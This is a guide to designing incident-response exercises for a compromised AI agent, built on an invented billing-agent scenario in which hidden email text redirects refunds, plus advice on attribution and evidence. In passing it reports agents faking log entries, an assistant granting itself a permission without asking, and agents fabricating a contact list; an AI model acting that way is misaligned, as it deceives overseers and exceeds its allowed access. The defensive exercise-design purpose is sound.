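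A live exercise can be small. FEMA has a separate category, the drill, for testing a single function against a set standard. A stop test on one agent is a drill, and it may be the best exercise for a company with little money to pay for, since it shows something about containment that no discussion can. The result applies only to that agent as the company had configured it that day.

### Why the linked format suits this subject

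In a real incident, the board sees only what management reports to it. The linked format reproduces this by giving the alerts and logs to the engineers, while the directors receive only what management sends them. Observers keep a timestamped copy of every message.

The NIST guide recommends that senior and operational teams first play separately, then hold a combined exercise to check how they coordinate. If the combined exercise takes place in one room, however, directors hear the engineers' doubts directly. Some leaders at OpenAI, for example, had not heard of the agents' message board. In a shared room, someone would probably have mentioned it to them, and the exercise would have missed that communication failure.

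After the exercise, the observers can compare what the engineers knew at a given minute with what the directors believed. Suppose the engineers find at minute 20 that the agent's key also opens the payroll system. An objective could require the board's next briefing to include this finding. If it doesn't, the observers can use the message log to find out who left it out.

In this format, the directors may have nothing to do for the first hour, so the engineers should start earlier, with the directors on call. If management hasn't contacted the directors by a set time, the observers record the failure and the facilitator brings the board in anyway.

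A linked exercise is also a poor place to start. If neither group has practised, it will mostly show that people have not read the plan. A short tabletop for each group first would show that with less effort.

### The players and what each decides

CISA's handbook says players must have the authority to speak for the organisation or department they represent. For an exercise about a compromised agent, the more useful test is whether each player has a decision to make.

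| Player | What the player decides |
|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Whether the alert is an incident, and whether to stop the agent at once |
| Incident lead, often the head of security | Which steps to take first, and when to tell the chief executive |
| Agent's business owner, the manager whose work it does | Which work can stop, and which work people must do by hand |
| Identity team, which issues accounts and keys | Which credentials to cancel, knowing what else will stop working |
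| Counsel | Whether the known facts create a duty to notify anyone |
| Communications lead | Who outside the company hears what, and from whom |
| Model supplier, which provides the AI model | Whether to suspend the account, and which records to hand over |
| Outside partner, such as a bank or customer | Whether to believe the warning and refuse the agent's requests |
| Chief executive | Whether to shut down a service that earns money, and when to call the chair |
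| Directors | Whether management's plan is acceptable, and whether they need independent advice |

Hays and White's list of typical players includes security staff, lawyers, public relations, human resources and the helpdesk, but doesn't specifically mention an agent's business owner. In the invented accounts department, this would be the head of accounts. She may know nothing about credentials, but she can say whether the agent had any reason to change a supplier's bank details, which the engineers probably can't.

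The engineer who built the agent often knows it best, so the designer will want their help with the scenario. CISA's handbook says that planners should not play, because they know what is coming. FEMA allows people to do both when resources are short, as long as they don't give the scenario away. It is usually better for the engineer to plan and a deputy to play. If the deputy can't find the agent's credentials, the company learns that it depends on one person.

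The model supplier and the outside partner may decline to come. In a functional exercise, Grance and colleagues use simulators, members of the exercise staff who play absent people and organisations. A simulated supplier may be more helpful than the real one, so someone on the planning team should call the supplier's ordinary support line beforehand and ask what records it would provide in an emergency, and how soon. The simulator can then give the same answer, even if that means no reply before Monday.

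## Writing the scenario

The scenario has to bring each player to the decision the exercise is meant to test. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA (2026), builds a scenario from a threat actor, the state of the world before play begins and a storyline. For a compromised agent, starting with the agent is easier, because its tools and credentials determine what can go wrong.

### Start from an agent the company runs

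The designer should pick a real agent from the company's inventory, preferably one that can spend money or write to another company's systems without human approval. Players find it harder to dismiss a story about software they use every day. ENISA also warns against scenarios that don't match the company's risks, such as a foreign state attacking a small business.

The designer then lists the agent's tools, its credentials and the other agents that act on its output. People often forget the other agents because they don't appear among the first agent's permissions. SANS, which sells security training, suggests picking a service account at random, asking what it has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach, and timing the answer. The designer can ask the same questions about the chosen agent. If the engineers need two days to answer, the company knows before the exercise begins that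 it can't quickly establish what the agent has done or what it can reach.

The earlier example was an accounts department that pays suppliers. A full scenario needs an agent that also acts inside other companies, so the example from here on is a different invented firm. It is headquartered and listed in New York and sells billing software to European customers, including a bank. Its billing team works in Frankfurt, and all times are Frankfurt time, six hours ahead of New York.

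The invented firm's billing agent reads customers' emails, queries their records, issues refunds and posts notices to customers' own systems, including a portal at the bank. It also renews customers' licences every evening. One service credential gives it access to all these tools, and access tokens obtained with that credential last an hour. The billing agent cannot release money alone, so it sends each refund to an approvals agent, which checks it against the firm's rules and pays it. Both agents run on the same AI model.

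### Choose the cause and keep it from the players

Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of attacker: an outsider with no special access, someone who controls material the agent reads, someone who tampers with a component such as a plug-in, an insider, and someone who has taken over an outside service the agent trusts. The billing agent reads email from strangers, so an attacker who controls what it reads is the natural choice. In the invented scenario, a customer's email contains hidden text telling the agent to send refunds to a new account.

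Attackers do plant instructions for AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a count of 506 planted instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The figure makes the scenario plausible, but the invented firm can't use it to estimate how likely such an email is, because a billing mailbox is very different from a site where agents gather.

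The facilitator needs to know what the hidden text made the agent do, but not its exact wording. Including a working instruction in the scenario document would be a risk, because staff may save the document where the company's real agents can read it.

The players should not learn the cause at the start. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a scenario published by a consultancy, is a good example. The support agent of a fictional booking-software company has changed reservations belonging to 19 customers, and the players must work out whether it was "tricked, broken or hijacked". A customer's request mentioned "the other properties in my group", which may have tricked the agent. A programming fault gave the agent access to every customer's data whenever it left out a customer number. An engineer then discovers that someone used the agent's key from an unfamiliar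 address to export every customer's guest records, almost ninety minutes before the request arrived. Each discovery supports a different explanation, more than one could be true, and the last update, ninety minutes in, doesn't settle the cause.

That is realistic, but makes it hard to judge whether the players investigated well. The designer of the billing scenario should therefore write down the true cause, so that the facilitator's answers are consistent, and reveal it in the discussion afterwards.

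Each early inject, such as a sudden rise in refunds, should fit all three explanations. An alert that mentioned a suspicious email would reveal the answer.

ENISA recommends giving players background in advance so that everyone understands the setting. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide for exercises that board members can join, says players should first see the scenario on the day. A designer can follow both by sending players a page on the agent and its normal work a week ahead, and holding back everything that happens after 16:10 on the fictional Friday until the exercise.

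### Plot the harm before writing the injects

The agent takes three actions a minute, close to the average in the Hugging Face intrusion. Each minute, it looks up a customer, issues a refund of about €2,000 to the false account and posts a notice of that refund to a customer's system. The notices go to smaller customers until 16:40 and then to the bank. All the figures are invented.

| Time | Event | Actions so far | False refunds | Entries at the bank |
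|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | The billing agent reads the planted instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16:25 | The approvals agent accepts the first altered refunds | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| 16:40 | The billing agent starts posting to the bank's portal | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 16:50 | The first alert arrives | 120 | 40 | 10 |
| 17:20 | Somebody orders the credential revoked | 210 | 70 | 40 |
| 18:20 | The last access token expires | 390 | 130 | 100 |

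Of the agent's 390 actions, 180 come after the order, because its last access token keeps working for an hour. The agent takes three actions a minute for the 70 minutes from 16:10 to the order at 17:20, and for the 60 minutes that follow. If someone had given the order as soon as the alert arrived, the agent would still have taken 300 actions. With ten-minute tokens, it would have taken 240, even with the order at 17:20. A shorter token lifetime, which an engineer could have set months earlier, would therefore have prevented more actions than an immediate response to the alert. Designers should do this calculation for their own agent before the exercise.

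The false refunds total about €80,000 when the alert arrives and about €260,000 when the last token expires. The 100 entries at the bank may matter more to the firm than the money. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs alone from systems it shares with others, where it can't act everywhere by itself. The invented firm can correct its own database, but it needs the bank's help to remove an entry from the bank's portal. A good plot includes at least one effect like this, because otherwise the engineers can repair everything without speaking to anyone outside the firm.

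The Friday afternoon start has a basis in real events. According to SANS's account of what is evidently the Hugging Face intrusion, the weekend's alerts had the wrong severity and paged nobody on call. If the invented firm missed its alert in the same way until 08:10 on Monday, the agent would have taken 11,520 actions by then.

### Why the approvals agent accepts the refunds

Directors may find the event at 16:25 the hardest part to believe. The firm installed the approvals agent as a check, and it passes every false refund.

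Reid and colleagues call this a confused deputy failure. An agent that lacks permission for an action asks another that has it, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. AI models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question whether an instruction is authorised. The billing agent's refund requests arrive in the usual format from the usual sender, and nothing in them shows that the new account number came from a stranger's email.

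*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes experiments with agents that arranged meetings for a professor and teaching assistants, and concludes that agents trained to be helpful can be gullible when they deal with agents working for someone else. For example, an instructor's agent may be allowed to announce a new deadline when a student's agent isn't, yet the two messages could look equally harmless. The paper argues that better models alone are unlikely to solve this problem, because the receiving agent needs to know who is allowed to say what in that course.

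If both agents tend to make the same mistakes, a second agent also adds less protection than a second person would. In a study of more than 350 models that Reid and colleagues cite, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The invented firm's two agents run on one model, so they probably share even more errors. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds that an approvals agent may treat the first agent's stated confidence as independent confirmation. A manager who then sees "verified" on a screen may believe there were two separate checks.

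The effect can spread beyond a pair of agents. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) models each agent as taking a weighted average of its own opinion and those of the agents it hears from, and compares the model with the behaviour of real AI agents. A single very stubborn or persuasive agent could lead the whole group to adopt its view. Agents that listened to one another less were harder to mislead, but they also found it harder to agree.

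Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with the right name, and the agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Newer models might give up sooner, but if a player proposes to email the billing agent and tell it to stop, the facilitator should reply that the refunds are continuing.

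A facilitator needs only a sentence of this during play: "The approvals agent checked the refunds against the rules, but it took the account numbers from the billing agent."

### Write the injects, including some that are wrong

ENISA advises planners to turn the storyline into a master scenario event list, a timetable of who receives what, when and through which channel. Some of the reports in it should be wrong, because early reports in real incidents often are. Synergetic Solutions' ground rules allow characters to give mistaken reports but never allow the narrator to mislead the players.

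In the booking scenario, an engineer notices that the AI supplier updated the model the evening before and concludes that the new model must behave differently. A colleague starts drafting a note to customers about the supplier's change. The theory is wrong, but it appeals to them because it makes the problem someone else's fault. A wrong report works best when a sensible person would want to believe it. Players also need a way to check it, such as making a phone call or looking at a log, because otherwise it only tests their luck.

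The table gives the full set of injects for the invented firm. The remarks in brackets are for the facilitator only.

| Time | Content | Recipient | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:50 | A medium-priority alert: refunds are running at four times the usual Friday rate. All sign-ins are valid. | On-call engineer | Is this an incident, and should the agent keep running? |
| 16:55 | A billing clerk writes: "That's the price correction we approved on Wednesday." (Wrong: the correction starts on Monday.) | On-call engineer | Accept the explanation, or check it first? |
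| 17:00 | A customer in Lyon calls. A notice in its system reports a refund to an account it does not own. | Head of billing | Who must hear about this now, and who leads the response? |
| 17:05 | The approvals agent's log shows that every refund passed its checks. | Incident lead | Does this clear the billing agent, or should both agents stop? |
| 17:10 | The billing agent is due to renew 60 licences at 20:00. Without renewal, those customers' software stops at midnight. | Head of billing | Stop everything, stop only the refunds, or wait? |
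| 17:15 | Cancelling the agent's key will delete its record of what it read today. Copying the record takes ten minutes. | Identity team | Copy first or cancel at once, and who decides? |
| 17:20 | The facilitator rules that the key is now cancelled. (Only if nobody has given the order.) | Everyone in the engineers' room | None. Observers note who could have given the order earlier. |
| 17:25 | A colleague sees the key marked as revoked and reports that the agent has stopped. (Wrong: its access token still works.) | Incident lead | What would confirm this, and what can the chief executive be told now? |
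| 17:35 | The bank's duty manager calls about 55 entries since 16:40 and asks whether to block the firm's connection. | Communications lead | What does the firm tell the bank, and who may ask it to block? |
| 17:45 | The bank sends a copy of one entry. It contains the name and account number of a person at another customer. | Counsel | Do the known facts create a duty to notify anyone? |
| 17:50 | An engineer finds the email with hidden text. The key was also used on Tuesday from an unfamiliar address. (An employee was working from home.) | Incident lead | Which explanation goes to the board, and with how much confidence? |
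| 17:55 | The chair is on a flight until 20:00. | Chief executive | Which director to call instead, and what to ask for? |
| 18:10 | Management's own briefing, exactly as the players have written it. | Directors | Is the plan acceptable, and is independent advice necessary? |
| 18:20 | The last access token expires and the agent stops. | Incident lead | What harm remains, and who is dealing with it? |
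| 18:30 | Customer support asks to restart the agent with a new key, in time for the renewals. (The email is still in the mailbox.) | Chief executive and directors | What evidence would justify a restart? |

The fifteen injects are spread over 100 minutes and among players in different rooms. The incident lead, who receives the most, has four over 75 minutes. This reduces the risk, which ENISA warns about, that too many injects, or injects that come too quickly, will paralyse the response. For a board tabletop with an hour of play, the designer could keep only the bank's call, the briefing and the request to restart. Someone would then have to write management's briefing in advance, and it should leave out one important fact that the directors can obtain by asking.

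### Plan for players who do something else

A storyline assumes that players will do roughly what the designer expects. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates. It reports that designers naturally think about what happens next and forget to ask what happens if players don't take the expected action. The exercises ran on software that waited for set milestones, so a team that missed a step the designer thought obvious could halt the whole exercise.

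Each row of the inject table therefore needs a fallback, such as the ruling at 17:20. If nobody picks up the bank's call at 17:35, the duty manager can block the connection without asking and send an angry email to the chief executive. The players may also act earlier than planned. If the communications lead calls the bank at 17:05, the duty manager finds 25 entries, because the agent posts one a minute, and the call at 17:35 becomes a follow-up.

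The designer should also decide beforehand what each order that participants are likely to give would stop. In the invented scenario, cancelling the key stops everything one hour later. Shutting the payment connection stops the refunds at once but not the notices, and a block by the bank stops only the entries in its portal. Vykopal and colleagues also recommend preparing replies to unexpected emails, and found AI tools useful for keeping a character's voice consistent. The designers still decided what the exercise should achieve.

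A fixed script is much less work, but it can contradict the players' decisions. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), a web agency suspects that a rival is copying a client's site, and the players discuss whether to block the traffic. The next update begins with the block already in place, even if the team decided to investigate first. The facilitator could explain this in one sentence, for instance by saying that a junior engineer applied the block without waiting.

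The same scenario handles a missing decision-maker better. The response plan names one security contractor who is allowed to switch off a feature that every client uses. When the decision is needed, she is unavailable, and the founder is in a sales meeting with her phone off. The players can't solve this by discussing the technology, because they need to know who else is allowed to decide.

### Keep the agent working while the players talk

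In many tabletop exercises, the facilitator reads out an update, the players talk for fifteen minutes, and nothing gets worse until the next update. The booking scenario has this weakness. Its agent makes 214 changes between 02:40 and 03:55, almost three a minute, and is still running when the players arrive. But none of the later updates reports a new change, so a team that takes an hour to stop the agent does no worse than one that takes five minutes.

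The milestones that Vykopal and colleagues use can have a similar effect, since the attacker may advance more slowly when the team is slow. That is reasonable for students who are learning a process. In an exercise about a compromised agent, the harm should progress with the clock, and only the information players receive should depend on what they ask for.

A visible counter of the agent's actions, for example a number on a shared screen, can make players feel the agent's speed as they talk. This is a design suggestion, without published evidence that it improves decisions. In the invented scenario, the counter starts at 120 when the alert arrives and rises by one every 20 seconds. If an hour of play has to cover the 90 minutes from the alert to the last token's expiry, it must rise by one about every 13 seconds instead. The counter stops when the players' orders would have stopped the agent,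 which may be some time after they think they have stopped it.

The counter makes delay visible without adding injects. When the identity team asks for ten minutes to copy the agent's record, everyone can see that the agent will take 30 more actions in that time. Ten of those are refunds, worth about €20,000 in all. The record may well be worth that much, but the players should know the amount when they choose. At 17:25, when a colleague reports that the agent has stopped, an attentive player will notice that the counter is still rising.

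Nobody would have a running count of the agent's actions in a real incident. If the exercise is meant to test whether engineers notice that the agent is still working, they should see the count only after asking for the agent's log. In a linked exercise, directors should not see it until the discussion afterwards. The count is best suited to a first tabletop, where it can show people new to the problem how much an agent can do during an ordinary conversation.

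### Make the decisions hard and the language plain

A rising counter could also push everyone towards switching the agent off at once. If stopping the agent did no harm, there would be no decision to discuss, so the invented agent has 60 licences to renew at 20:00. Stopping it protects the refunds and the bank but could leave 60 businesses unable to send their own bills from midnight.

The facilitator should let the players find the solution themselves. If a person can renew a licence in five minutes, three people can renew all 60 in an hour and forty minutes. The head of billing may know this, but the engineers probably don't, so somebody needs to ask her. Before the exercise, the designer can give the questions to two colleagues who won't be playing. If they agree immediately on every answer, the scenario needs more of these conflicts.

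The National AI Centre tells its facilitators that the aim is to bring out trade-offs and gaps rather than reach a single correct outcome. It also tells them to press for specifics, so when a player says "we would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. In an exercise about an agent, when a player says "we would cut its access", the facilitator should likewise ask which key they would revoke, who would authorise it and how they would know it had worked.

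Technical detail can take up most of a short session. The National AI Centre asks facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works and back to accountability and decisions. That advice is sound as long as directors still hear the technical facts that change their decision. At 17:25, an engineer in the invented firm might receive this message: "Key revoked 17:20. The payment system is still accepting requests with a token issued at 17:19." The directors' version could read: "Management has ordered the agent stopped. It can still issue refunds until about 18:20." Both messages show that the agent can still use the payment system, but directors don't need to know what a token is to ask what management is doing about the next hour.

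## Testing attribution and evidence preservation

In the invented scenario, an engineer finds the email with hidden text at 17:50, an hour after the first alert. The email shows only that somebody tried to mislead the agent, though many players will consider the case solved. They still have to show that the agent read the email before the first false refund, and that the refunds came from the agent and not from somebody using its key. They can do that only if the company kept the right records and somebody saved them in time, so it makes sense to test attribution and evidence preservation together.

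### What to establish, and in what order

Players should establish which credential was used, then which agent or person used it, then on whose behalf, and finally what caused the action. The affected system usually logs the credential, so the identity team can find it in minutes, while finding the cause may take weeks. A team that starts with the cause will probably spend its first half hour debating theories that checking the credential could have quickly ruled out.

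At the invented firm, the payment system's log records the approvals agent's credential, because that agent releases the money. A player who reads only that log will blame the wrong agent. The approvals agent's log shows that every request came from the billing agent. The billing agent was working for the billing department under a standing order to handle refund requests, but no employee had asked for these refunds. The email explains why the agent requested them anyway.

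A suitable objective is that, within 30 minutes of the alert, the players name the credential, the agent and the department it was working for, with a record to support each answer, and say that they don't yet know the cause. They fail if they name a cause without a record to support it, even if they are right, because rewarding a lucky guess would encourage them to guess in a real incident.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, lists what each log entry should contain: the chain of people and agents behind the action, the agent that chose it, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority at that moment and the rules the system checked. Before the exercise, the designer can ask an engineer to fill in those fields for one ordinary refund made by the company's real agent. Any field the engineer can't fill in will also be missing for a false refund.

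### Telling the explanations apart

A planted instruction, a faulty task and a stolen key can all produce the same line in a log. An insider is a fourth possible explanation, and it overlaps with the others because an employee could plant the instruction, change the agent's task or steal the key. The table lists the record that best distinguishes each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Record to check | What would separate them |
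|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction or faulty task | What the agent read before the first false refund | The false account number appears in outside text, or only in the firm's own data and orders |
| Planted instruction or stolen key | The agent's tool log beside the payment log | The agent's log contains every refund request, or some requests came from elsewhere |
| Planted instruction or insider | The mail server's delivery record | The text came from outside, or from an employee's account |
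| Faulty task or stolen key | Sign-in addresses and the agent's tool log | The requests came from the agent's own machine, or from another one |
| Faulty task or insider | The change history of the agent's orders | Somebody made an honest mistake in an approved change, or made a change that nobody approved |
| Stolen key or insider | The log of who took the key from storage, and from which device | An outsider used the key, or an employee did |

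Comparing the two logs is mostly counting. By 17:50, the fictional agent has requested 100 false refunds. If the payment system recorded 100 and the agent's log shows 100 matching requests, it is unlikely that a thief was using the key separately. If the agent's log shows only 60, somebody or something else requested the other 40.

An AI agent's error can look like an attack. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, without being told to, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission itself. An investigator who saw only the attempted change might reasonably have suspected an insider.

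The agent's log is also weaker evidence than the payment system's, because the agent may have written it. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in their logs. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, centres on the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects". Players should therefore support each important finding with at least one log that the agent could not write to, such as the payment system's or the mail server's.

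Someone will probably suggest asking the agent why it acted as it did. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, treats an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence. The facilitator can show this by having the billing agent reply that it was applying Wednesday's price correction, the same wrong explanation the billing clerk gave at 16:55. Players may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

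### Shared keys and chains of agents

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that if an agent works through an employee's login, the log can't show whether the employee acted, the agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. If the agent uses a shared service account instead, the log doesn't identify the employee. In an example from Biometric Update, an employee asks an assistant for access to a dashboard, and the assistant grants it through a shared administrator account. The log records the account's name but not who requested the access or whether anyone approved it.

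Some companies keep keys away from their agents by routing requests through a proxy that adds the key before forwarding them. This protects the key but can make it harder to trace an action to a particular agent. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a single credential behind the proxy makes every agent look identical in the logs.

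Delegation can break the chain of attribution even when each agent has its own key. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that hands a task to an agent B, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request, but not that A started the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain. At the invented firm, the designer could pick 20 false refunds from the payment log and count how many the players trace back through the approvals agent to the billing agent and its orders. Tracing 15 would give a score of 75%.

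In a large group of agents, even a complete chain may not identify a culprit. *HANSARD* uses the term "attribution laundering" for a harmful act spread over interchangeable agents so that no single agent makes a difference to the result. An investigator who tests each agent by asking whether the harm would have happened without it will therefore clear them all. If a company's agents take work from a shared queue, it is more useful to identify which group of agents did it and which manager is responsible for that group.

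The bank in the scenario has even less evidence. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a service that an agent has harmed can see the actions, the accounts and the network traffic, but these don't identify the AI supplier or the customer account behind the agent. The paper cites the separate investigations at Hugging Face and OpenAI as an example. When the bank's duty manager calls at 17:35, he has 55 entries that arrived under the firm's credential, but he cannot know about the email. The firm has the email but may not know what its agent posted at the bank.

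### What separate identities and delegation records add

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles for identifying agents. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. Its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

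An agent's separate identity shows investigators which agent acted, and the link to whoever launched it helps establish on whose behalf it acted. The protected record makes both findings easier to trust. It should include actions the system refused, because a series of refused attempts may show when the agent's behaviour first changed.

Thakker suggests that an agent doing a job for the business should act under its own identity alone, and that an agent doing a task for one person should also include that person's identity in each request, so that the log has both. The OAuth Token Exchange standard already supports this by letting an agent act for Emily under its own name while the system records hers too. The invented billing agent does a job for the business, so its log should contain its own name and a reference to the standing order.

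None of this explains why an agent acted. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a log that records each action under the delegation that authorised it, whether or not the person who delegated the work wanted the action. A refund caused by hidden text would appear under the billing department's authority, like any proper refund. Whether an injection caused an action is outside the paper's scope. The log can show that an agent has started to do something new, such as sharing data outside the company, but the change could have an innocent cause.

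Few companies will have all this in place by the time of their exercise. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update's conference report, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, concludes that the market still has to work out what evidence to require and when. But a company can make the list of identities now. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, advises cataloguing keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything happens.

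The facilitator can also use the exercise to show directors the value of better records. The engineers first work for ten minutes from the company's existing logs, then from a version to which the designer has added separate identities and delegation references. If the second version lets them answer in two minutes what they could not answer from the first, the directors have a concrete reason to pay for the change.

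### The evidence and how long it lasts

Investigators of ordinary intrusions learn to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. The same rule works for an agent, although some of the items are unfamiliar. This table shows how long each item lasts at the invented firm.

| Evidence | What it can show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Running memory, including the text the agent is working on | Which instruction the agent was following | Until the program or machine restarts |
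| Record of the documents the agent retrieved | Whether the hidden text reached the agent, and when | Until somebody cancels the key |
| Stored agent memory, the notes it keeps between tasks | Whether the instruction could return in a later task | Until the agent rewrites its notes |
| Supplier-held logs | The exact text the model received and produced | 24 hours after each request |
| Conversation and tool logs | What the agent did or tried to do, and in what order | 14 days |
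| Model version, prompts and settings | The conditions for a fair rerun | Until the next update |
| Mail, payment and sign-in logs | An independent check on the agent's log | 90 days |
| Entries in the bank's portal | What the bank received | Until the bank corrects them |

A real company's figures will differ, sometimes greatly, so the designer should ask for them before the exercise. Some customers have an agreement that their AI supplier keeps no requests, usually for good privacy reasons, so they can't get copies from it after an incident. If nobody at the company knows how long an item is kept, the designer has found a weakness before the exercise starts.

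Running memory is the evidence people lose most often, because restarting a faulty machine is a normal way to fix it and erases the memory. On a rented cloud machine, an engineer can usually save a snapshot in a few minutes, but many snapshots copy only the disk. Players who say "we'll take a snapshot" should have to say which kind. If the AI model runs at a supplier, the company's machine holds only the text it exchanged with the model, and what happened inside the model cannot be recovered. That text is still the best evidence of what information the agent had.

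Someone has to request the supplier's records. NIST and CISA's final guidance on protecting tokens calls for cloud providers and their customers to coordinate on incident investigation, among other tasks, according to Help Net Security's summary, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). In the exercise, a player should be able to name the person who may ask the supplier for logs and the address that person would write to on a Friday evening.

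Differences in time zone can also mislead players. If the invented firm's mail server uses Frankfurt time and its payment system uses New York time, a false refund issued minutes after the agent read the email will seem to come almost six hours before it. A team that overlooks the difference will conclude that the email can't be the cause. The designer can leave such a mismatch in the logs, as long as the time zones appear somewhere a careful player would look.

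### Custody and legal hold

The company may later have to convince a court, an insurer or the bank that nobody changed a saved record, so it keeps a chain of custody. This is a written account of who copied each item, when, from where and how, and who has handled it since. The person who makes the copy also calculates a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. If anyone alters even one letter of the file, recalculating the hash gives a different result. Investigators then work on a second copy and leave the original alone.

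These steps are easy, but people forget them when they are in a hurry. An engineer who pastes log lines into a chat message, for example, loses the proof of where they came from. To check for this, an observer can pick one item the players say they have saved and ask for the file, its hash and the name of the person who copied it.

A legal hold is an order, normally from counsel, to stop deleting records that may matter to a lawsuit or an investigation. The duty to keep records generally begins when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation, though the details vary by country. When an AI agent is compromised, the company has to send the order to employees and also stop automatic deletion and any agent that rewrites its own notes. The company's hold doesn't bind the AI supplier or the bank, so counsel has to ask each of them separately to keep their records.

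The players should therefore name the person who can switch off the automatic deletion, because counsel almost certainly can't. They should also decide who may read the saved material. The billing agent's records contain customers' names and account numbers, so a copy that the whole engineering department can open would create a new privacy problem.

### Why a rerun may not settle the cause

Engineers often try to find a fault by reproducing it. With an agent, they would give a copy the same email in a test system and watch what it does. The result is helpful, but easy to read too much into.

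*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, warns that even reconstructing every input can't guarantee a unique explanation, because an AI model may respond differently to the same inputs each time. The inputs are also hard to restore. The supplier may have updated the model, the customer's record may have changed, and the agent's notes may contain something the test copy lacks.

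Suppose the invented firm's engineers run the copy 20 times with the email and it never changes an account number. The email could still be the cause, since the real agent needed to follow the hidden text only once. An agent that followed it in 14% of runs would have about a 5% chance of 20 harmless runs in a row.

A better test is to run the copy 20 times with the email and 20 times without it. If the copy alters account numbers in seven runs with the email and in none without it, the engineers have good evidence that the email can cause the behaviour. They still need the saved records to show that it did so on that Friday, above all the time the agent read the email and the account number it used next.

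The OpenClaw study has investigators trace each significant action back through the agent's transcript and place it in one of four classes: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or its origin is indeterminate. An exercise should accept "indeterminate" as a good answer when the records support nothing stronger. Some players will find this hard, particularly if the chief executive wants to know who was responsible.

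### Using AI to read the evidence

An agent can leave more records than people can read in an evening. In July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion to review. Its own analysis agents used the log to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

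Hugging Face's investigators first tried leading commercial models, which run on their suppliers' computers. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident.

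The designer can easily test this by giving the security team a harmless sample of old attack logs a week before the exercise and asking them to analyse it with whatever AI tool they would use in an emergency. The team may find that the tool refuses, or that company policy forbids sending it customers' data. It is much better to discover either problem before a real incident.

There is less evidence on whether the answers are right. Hugging Face's disclosure has no figures on how often its analysis agents made mistakes, and METR's researchers often found theirs unreliable. A good timeline doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since Hugging Face and METR disagreed about the attacking agents' goal. These are two teams' experiences, not controlled tests, so a company can't use them to estimate its own tool's error rate. They suggest that AI analysis is more useful for finding the entries a person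 should read than for deciding the cause.

A company can measure its own tool's accuracy, because the designer of an exercise knows the right answer. The designer can mix the invented agent's actions, including its 130 false refunds, into an ordinary day's log, add the harmless sign-in from an employee's home, and have the tool list every false refund with the supporting log line. If the tool lists 125 refunds and 5 of them are genuine, it has found 120 of the 130 false refunds, and 4% of its answers are wrong. A person then has to check the tool's explanation of the cause.

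The analysis agent may also read and follow the hidden text that misled the billing agent. It should therefore work on copies, without the power to send messages, change records or reach the internet. A player who proposes giving the evidence to the company's usual AI assistant, with its usual permissions, risks repeating the accident.

### Three injects on evidence

These invented injects fit into the timetable for the billing agent. As before, the remarks in brackets are for the facilitator only.

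| Time | Content | Recipient | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | The billing agent's key also read 900 customer records at 15:55, from a machine the agent does not use. (A weekly reporting program shares the key.) | Identity team | Is this a thief, and which record would settle it? |
| 18:05 | The AI supplier's support desk will delete each of today's requests after 24 hours unless the registered account owner asks it to keep them. (The owner left the firm in March.) | Counsel | Who can ask now, and for which records? |
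| 18:25 | An engineer offers to rebuild the agent's machine from a clean copy within 15 minutes, in time for the renewals. (Nobody has saved its memory.) | On-call engineer | Rebuild it, wait, or use another machine? |

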